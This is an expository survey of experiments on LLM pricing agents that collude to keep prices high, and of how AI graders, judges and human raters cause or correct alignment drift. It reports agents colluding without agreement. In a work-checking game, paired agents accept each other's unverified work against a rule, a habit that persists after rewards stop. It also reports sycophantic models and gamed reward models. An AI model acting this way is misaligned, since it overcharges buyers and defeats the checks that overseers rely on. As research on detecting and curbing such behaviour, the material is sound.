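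Lee found that sellers often didn't respond to undercutting. In markets with four sellers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always started at $3.00 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at $2.50, both well above the monopoly price. They lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped adjusting. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini cut its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Some high prices may persist because the agents stop searching for better prices too early.

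The cause of high prices matters for predicting what better models will do, even though buyers pay the same either way. If agents price high only because they stop searching too soon, they may compete harder as they improve, but if they do it to avoid retaliation, they may get better at keeping prices high.

### When sellers can talk

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, ran one with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each unit was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. The sellers could message one another in ten of the twenty sessions.

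With messages, the sellers coordinated more and asked for higher prices. The average trade price rose from $87.71 to $90.52, but total seller profit fell from $613 to $451. Profit seems to have fallen because the sellers made fewer trades, roughly 43 instead of 79 when total profit is divided by the margin on each trade. By the same rough calculation, buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410. The ranges of uncertainty overlap for both price and profit, so the evidence that messages encouraged coordination is stronger than the evidence that coordination reduced the sellers' profit.

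Pressure from management had a larger effect. In some sessions, the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't keep healthy margins, and the average trade price rose to $96.26. Without that threat, a warning that a regulator was reading the sellers' messages lowered the price to $86.24. When sellers received both the threat and the warning, the price was $96.16, so the warning had almost no effect in that case.

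The $90 benchmark is questionable because each seller can sell only one unit per round and there are as many buyers as sellers. Undercutting doesn't win a seller any extra customers, so competition doesn't push the price towards $90 or any other price between $80 and $100.

### More sellers and different programs

Real markets often have more than two sellers, and the sellers may use different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much these differences matter, using a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ten runs per condition. They began with patience, meaning how much a seller values future profits. In their simplest model, two sellers can keep prices high if both value next round's profit, relative to this round's, by at least

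(profit from cheating − profit from colluding) ÷ (profit from cheating − profit from competing)

If the punishment is permanent competition, the figures above make this (41.2 − 33.7) ÷ (41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4. Keppo and colleagues told patient agents to use a value of 0.95 and impatient agents to use zero. Two patient agents averaged $1.80, 22% above the competitive price, while two impatient ones charged the competitive price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one ended up 10% above that price. In another pairing, where one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, the increase was only 7%.

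Telling a model that earlier profits are better may not be enough to change the prices it sets. When Fish and colleagues added such an instruction to the sales prompt, the average price stayed at $1.69.

With more sellers, prices first rose and then fell. Keppo and colleagues reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the two-firm competitive price for three, four and five patient agents, respectively. The competitive price falls as firms enter, so the table also compares each result with the competitive price that the same demand formula gives for that number of sellers.

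| Sellers | Average price | Increase as published | Competitive price for that many sellers | Increase above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for a market of that size. Five sellers never settled on similar prices within 1,000 rounds, which Keppo and colleagues count as a failure to collude. But even the lowest of the five prices in the final round averaged 15% above the competitive level.

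When a language model competes with a Q-learning program, it also matters whether the Q-learner is still learning. These pairs never settled on a stable price, but prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it when it had not. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with one less than half its size barely lowered the price. The larger model tended to set the price level and the smaller one followed.

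Lee tested cheap models from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum, in markets with four sellers. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table gives profit and surplus per 100 customers.

| Sellers | Average price | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.33 | $32.60 | $102.00 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $2.05 | $80.40 | $36.00 |
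| Four Claude | $1.91 | $70.60 | $49.90 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | $67.30 | $23.50 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | $43.90 | $86.10 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | $25.50 | $29.00 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | $76.40 | $35.30 |
| One of each | $1.41 | $33.50 | $97.80 |

Using different models doesn't reliably prevent high prices. The most profitable combination was two Gemini and two Claude sellers, and on average mixed markets weren't significantly less collusive than markets where every seller used the same model. The market with one seller of each kind was close to competitive, which supports the sceptics' argument that results for identical models may exaggerate the danger. Which models were used mattered at least as much as whether they were mixed.

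The GPT sellers earned less than competitive firms would, but their customers were worse off than under a monopoly, so measuring profit alone would have missed the harm. Their prices drifted up and down without settling, and their notes almost never mentioned cooperation. This looks more like poor pricing than collusion.

Profit can also be a misleading sign of which seller is keeping prices high. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price level high, at an average of $1.85, while DeepSeek charged $1.79 and earned more.

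The markets in all these experiments are simple. Costs never change, and high prices don't attract new competitors. The experiments show that language models can keep prices high on their own, but not how much a real customer would overpay.

### Does collusion outlast its cause?

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether agents keep colluding after the reason to collude is gone. The main experiment used a work-checking game instead of a market. Two agents each check a piece of code, then accept or reject each other's work. They are allowed to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the log is far too long to fit in the messages they can send. They must therefore reject everything to obey the rule, even though they usually earn more by accepting. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both accepted.

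Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and replayed it with one change at a time. Cahyono did this for 15 pairs for each of three models.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

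The percentages are the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted. When Cahyono stopped the rewards and wiped only one agent's memory, that agent went back to rejecting unverified work, but its partner still accepted it 56–99% of the time. When the rewards continued, many pairs began colluding again.

Making it possible to follow the rule worked much better than replacing an agent. Once complete logs could get through, the agents almost always rejected work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty. They therefore seem to have accepted earlier work more out of a habit of trusting summaries than out of loyalty to a partner. For developers who use AI agents to check one another, removing a bad incentive may not be enough if the agents remember what they did under it.

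Cahyono also ran two small market pilots, but neither could show whether high prices persist in the same way. In the pricing pilot, new agents started above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller didn't restore competition. In the double auction, nothing Cahyono changed moved prices, not even wiping the sellers' memories.

### Remedies

Garra tested three ways to bring prices down in the two-firm market, with seven runs for each prompt and remedy:

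1. A warning in the prompt tells the agents that someone is monitoring the market.
2. A penalty reduces the profit that an agent sees. It equals the estimated chance of detection multiplied by the overcharges the agent has built up, and the agents don't know the formula.
3. A third seller enters and sets random prices centred on $1.47.

| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, sales prompt | Competitive benchmark |
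|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

With the profit prompt, the penalty nearly eliminated the overcharge, while the warning removed a bit more than half of it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found a similar pattern in a market where firms choose quantities. An enforced ban worked, but one written into the prompt was unreliable. A real regulator would struggle to copy Garra's penalty because it depends on the competitive price, which the simulation supplies exactly but a regulator would have to estimate from costs and demand.

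Adding a third seller lowered prices most, but part of that drop is ordinary competition. It also pushed prices below the benchmark, possibly because the agents were reacting to a rival that priced at random. Since this remedy needs a real business willing to enter the market, it is closer to a policy to encourage competition than to a rule for software.

### Competition law in 2026

High prices generally count as illegal price-fixing only if competitors agreed on them. Courts can find an agreement more easily when competitors give private data to the same software. On July 29, 2026, a US appeals court considered a claim by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels, as the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026) reports in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*. The guests allege that the hotels gave private data on prices and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The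 court found the alleged antitrust violation plausible, but said that using an algorithm isn't anticompetitive in itself.

Regulators are paying attention too. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." The AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion reports in *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026) that European Commission guidelines adopted in September let shared pricing algorithms count as evidence that several firms dominate a market together. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the market for AI agents in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026).

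Restricting shared data could help, since Keppo and colleagues found much smaller price increases when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. But many firms publish their prices, and the agents in the two-firm experiments needed no other information from their rivals. A shopkeeper who asked a chatbot whether it would collude might also get false reassurance. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it said it wouldn't help and called price-fixing illegal and unethical, but the same underlying model, GPT-4, had kept prices high in their experiments without any agreement that a court could point to.

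## When does a relative score stay tied to human welfare?

A simple model shows when picking the highest-scoring system also means picking a good one. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Give each version of a system a score

q = u + b

where u is its value to people and b is whatever graders wrongly reward, such as false confidence or a familiar style. A developer compares several versions and keeps the one with the highest q. If u and b follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings, on average,

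(Var(u) + Cov(u, b)) ÷ Var(q)

points of value. Var, the variance, measures how much the versions differ. Cov, the covariance, is negative when versions with more b tend to have less u. Var(q) is always positive, so selecting on q raises u only if Var(u) + Cov(u, b) is positive.

| | Mild conflict | Strong conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Var(u) | 1 | 1 |
| Var(b) | 1 | 4 |
| Cov(u, b) | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Var(q) | 1 | 2.6 |
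| Value gained per extra point of score | 0.5 | −0.08 |
| Best of ten versions: gain in score | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Best of ten versions: gain in value | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The gap between score and value widens in both columns, so both show alignment drift. Under mild conflict, people still get a better system, but under strong conflict they get a slightly worse one with a much better score. If b is unrelated to u, selection always helps, but it helps less the more b varies. Noise in the grader therefore makes selection less effective, but selection does harm only when the grader rewards something that tends to go with lower value.

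### What makes the difference

A check from outside the group of AI systems reduces b. In *Absolute Zero*, Python ran the programs, so a wrong answer couldn't win by sounding right, and the gains carried over to other tests. Making a judge commit to its own answer first has a similar effect if the judge can solve the problem. Neither method helps with behavior it doesn't check, such as refusals.

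Adding graders helps only if their biases differ. Averaging removes the random part of b, but if each grader's b has a covariance of −1.2 with value, so does the average. Under strong conflict, a panel of a hundred such graders still gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so selection lowers value. If b were unrelated to value for half of them, the covariance would be −0.6 and selection would raise value. This is why eight AI reviewers with similar errors were worth only about three human ones. Mixing pricing agents from different companies didn't reliably protect buyers either.

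Selecting with the same grader can raise value at first and lower it later. Under mild conflict, a developer who keeps selecting will eventually use up the easy improvements, leaving versions that are almost equally valuable. Say the standard deviation of u falls from 1 to 0.4 while its correlation with b stays at −0.5. Then Var(u) is 0.16, the covariance is −0.2, and each extra point of score loses about 0.05 of value. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they optimized against an imperfect reward model, with true quality rising and then falling.

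Graders can also judge their own interests correctly and miss the harm to everyone else. If v is the value to those who decide the score and h is the harm to others, then u = v − h, and selecting on v raises u only if

Cov(v, h) < Var(v)

A relative score stays tied to human welfare only if others lose less than a point for each extra point the deciders gain. In the two-firm pricing market, when the price rose from $1.47 to $1.80, buyers lost about $1.40 for each extra dollar of profit. The buyers could refuse to buy, but an agent scored on profit had no reason to count their losses.

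### Where the conflict comes from

The model assumes that u and b conflict. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains how such a conflict can arise simply because a measure is incomplete. In this theory, people care about several features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the AI eventually has to take resources from the features its objective omits to improve the ones it includes.

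Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one path, with starting values chosen for illustration and a minimum of zero for every feature.

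| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimized | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early on, the system gives up a little diversity for a lot of revenue, and everyone gains, but each further increase in revenue requires giving up more diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every ignored feature ends at its minimum. Under broader conditions, any incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. Those conditions include real trade-offs between the features and at least one ignored feature that can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. If well-being in the example couldn't fall below 4, full optimization would do much less damage.

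They also prove that two remedies work in their theory. One is to stop the AI from changing the features its objective leaves out, which is hard if nobody has listed them. The other is to update the objective regularly so that it always rewards what people currently care about most. Updating guarantees improvement only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the objective is updated. If the AI might be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues tested, with partial success, are a rough version of regular updating.

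Under this theory, a measure that people design and apply entirely themselves would fail in the same way as an AI grader's if it left out the same things.

### Does AI checking make drift faster?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI graders add a danger of their own. They treat alignment as something that needs constant upkeep:

change in alignment = safety work + inherited alignment − η × gap

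Inherited alignment comes from training on human writing. The gap is the difference between the work AI agents can do and the work people can check, and η sets how fast alignment erodes when nobody is checking. If AI systems do the checking, η becomes η × κ, where κ is much greater than 1.

For example, if safety work and inheritance add 0.05 a year to alignment, η is 0.1 and the gap is 0.3, alignment improves by 0.02 a year. With AI checkers and a κ of 5, it falls by 0.10 a year. However, if AI checking also narrowed the gap from 0.3 to 0.05, alignment would improve by 0.025 a year, slightly faster than without AI checkers. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI checking narrows the gap by a larger factor than κ. Catalini and colleagues say that the gap only appears to narrow, because the checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks.

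They assume the size of κ rather than estimate it, and they only sketch AI-led checking, leaving the full formal treatment to a later version. There is good evidence that models share errors, but shared errors by themselves only make a check less useful. A check is worse than none only if it changes what people do. For example, they might stop looking for themselves because the AI approved the work, or they might train a model on the approvals. Zhou's arithmetic experiment shows the danger of training on approvals in small models, but it doesn't provide a value of κ for an economy.

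Another part of their argument needs no κ. They measure harmful output as

amount of AI work × share nobody checks × share that departs from what people intended

If AI systems do 1,000 tasks, people can check 600 of them, and a tenth of the unchecked tasks go wrong, that leaves 40 bad results. If the number of tasks grows to 10,000 and people can still check only 600, it leaves 940, so tenfold growth in AI work produces more than 23 times as much harm. Companies may accept this because much of the harm falls on others, so Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance. They make an exception for work that is much easier to check than to do, such as a mathematical proof.

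### How much human checking is enough?

People can't grade everything, but a small human-graded sample can correct a large AI-graded one. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

estimate = AI pass rate on the large sample + (human pass rate − AI pass rate) on the small sample

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People grade another 200 and pass 72%, while the judge passes 81% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 9 = 71%.

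The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't save many human grades. Suppose people and the judge both graded 200 answers, and the judge passed 24 that people failed and failed 6 that people passed. The margin of error is then about 5.3 points, compared with 6.2 for the human grades alone. People would need about 280 grades to match that, so the 10,000 AI grades replace about 80 human ones. A weighted version of the formula, which relies less on the judge when its grades match people's poorly, raises the number replaced to about 110. More AI grades would barely help, because the correction still depends on 200 human grades.

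Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this problem is general. With unlimited AI grades, the most that any unbiased method can do is multiply the value of a random human sample by

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge is right about the answers no more often than the model is right about the questions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

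For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a judge makes 10 mistakes in grading it. The judge is most useful if it flags all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones, which makes the factor 1.8. If it passes every answer instead, it still grades 90 correctly but identifies none of the wrong ones, so it saves no human labels. To measure this model's accuracy to within 2 points, people would need to grade about 860 answers without a judge and at least 430 with one.

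Dorner and colleagues also tested models from 2023 and 2024 on a multiple-choice exam and a chat benchmark. The possible savings stayed below a factor of 2, and often well below it, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the limit is a mathematical result, so it applies to any new model that is at least as good as its judge.

An uncorrected judge can even reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and all 100 of its answers are used as the key. Model A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. B is better, but each extra right answer contradicts the key, so A scores 90 and B scores 80. On the multiple-choice exam, using the answers of a model with 79% accuracy as the key badly distorted the ranking of the top ten models.

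The limit is looser when grading is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the factor can reach 8. Carefully choosing which answers people grade, instead of picking them at random, may also help a little. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that choosing comparisons well helped much more after the judge's position bias was corrected.

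Human labels used to correct a judge's bias also go out of date, because the bias depends on the model being graded. In Zhou's main experiment, 21% of the model's answers were correct before training, but the judge accepted about 72%. A developer correcting for this bias would have subtracted 51 points from the judge's acceptance rate. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, so the same correction would give an accuracy of 43%, more than twice the real figure of 20%. A developer who trains a model on a judge's verdicts therefore needs new human labels after each round.

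*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects for AI labellers' errors without using human labels. It estimates each labeller's error rates by comparing how several of them label the same items. In one reanalysis it used no human labels, where an earlier method used 500. But it assumes that the labellers' errors are independent among items with the same true label and the same observable task features, such as difficulty. If the labellers share a mistake for some other reason, the method can count it as correct.

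### Checking what the AI passed over

Grading only what AI systems select can't show what they missed. In the hypothetical conference from *Multi-Agent Screening*, AI reviewers nominated 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accepted 120 of those. Without further assumptions, the reviewers might have found anywhere from 13% to all of the good papers, because any number of the 800 papers they didn't nominate might also be good.

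An audit narrows this range. Experts read a random sample of 192 of the 800 rejected papers, which is enough to estimate the number of good papers the reviewers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. If 36 of the 192 are good, the estimate is 150 missed papers, and the reviewers found between 38% and 55% of the good ones. The audit uses nearly all of a budget of 200 extra expert reviews. Adding a fourth AI reviewer similar to the first three would probably cost less, but it would find at most 30 more good papers and leave the total unknown.

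The size of the audit depends on the accuracy the conference wants, not on how many AI reviewers it uses, which helps anyone overseeing many agents. However, a small sample may miss rare failures. If 300 randomly chosen items are all fine, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

At Netflix, one AI writes short explanations of why a member might like a film, and another decides whether each explanation is good enough to show. During a test, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people regraded about 300 of them, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026). Netflix retunes the judge if its verdicts drift from those of the human graders, and a person has to approve any change to its criteria. A sample that size can show that the judge has become too lenient overall. But it would usually miss a fault that appears in 1 explanation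 out of 1,000, even though hundreds of members might see such explanations every week.

Google published its own advice on auditing AI judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes three parts:

1. Run the judge several times on the same answer and measure how much its score varies.
2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.
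3. Have separate judges score separate criteria, and run at least two different models on each answer.

Only the comparison with experts tests whether the judge is right, because a judge that passes everything gives perfectly stable scores. Google also suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. That works if only one model gets worse, but not if both make the same mistake. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops near-copies from dominating a vote, but two judges may agree because both are right, and human labels are the surest way to check whether they are.

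### When the human standard moves

All these corrections treat human judgments as the truth, but the same person's judgment can change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times, though nobody told the researchers.

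The researchers' overall ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. One researcher's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be due to chance. The relative importance that the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did stay stable.

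Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. Tuning may still have helped, because the correction was imprecise and, on average, nearly three of the six AI-generated ideas were the same in both rounds. But the result shows how researchers could mistake more generous raters for better ideas if their study had no repeated item.

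Other evaluations rarely allow this check. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks don't record whether human raters agree with themselves, and that agreement between raters is often below accepted thresholds. Repeating a human study later may also be impractical. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on decisions that European executives face, warns that a new group of experts would give different numbers. Once the original experts are no longer available, adding newer models means rerunning the whole study.

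The supply of experts could shrink too. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to check work by first doing it, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer experts later. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their argument, but it is too early to tell whether fewer people will be able to check AI work.

Adding human raters can average out random changes of mind, but not a mistake that most raters make. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which became too eager to agree with users after OpenAI updated it using user preferences. Arena's voters likewise showed only a weak preference for accurate models. In the simple model, human approval is also u + b, and training on it can raise b.

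A result measured later, without relying on opinion, is harder to distort. Catalini and colleagues describe an AI tutor that keeps students engaged and satisfied by subtly giving them the answers. The students might rate it highly, and so might an AI judge trained on their ratings. An exam taken without the tutor would show how much they had learned, but the results might arrive months later, after the developer had trained the next version on the ratings.
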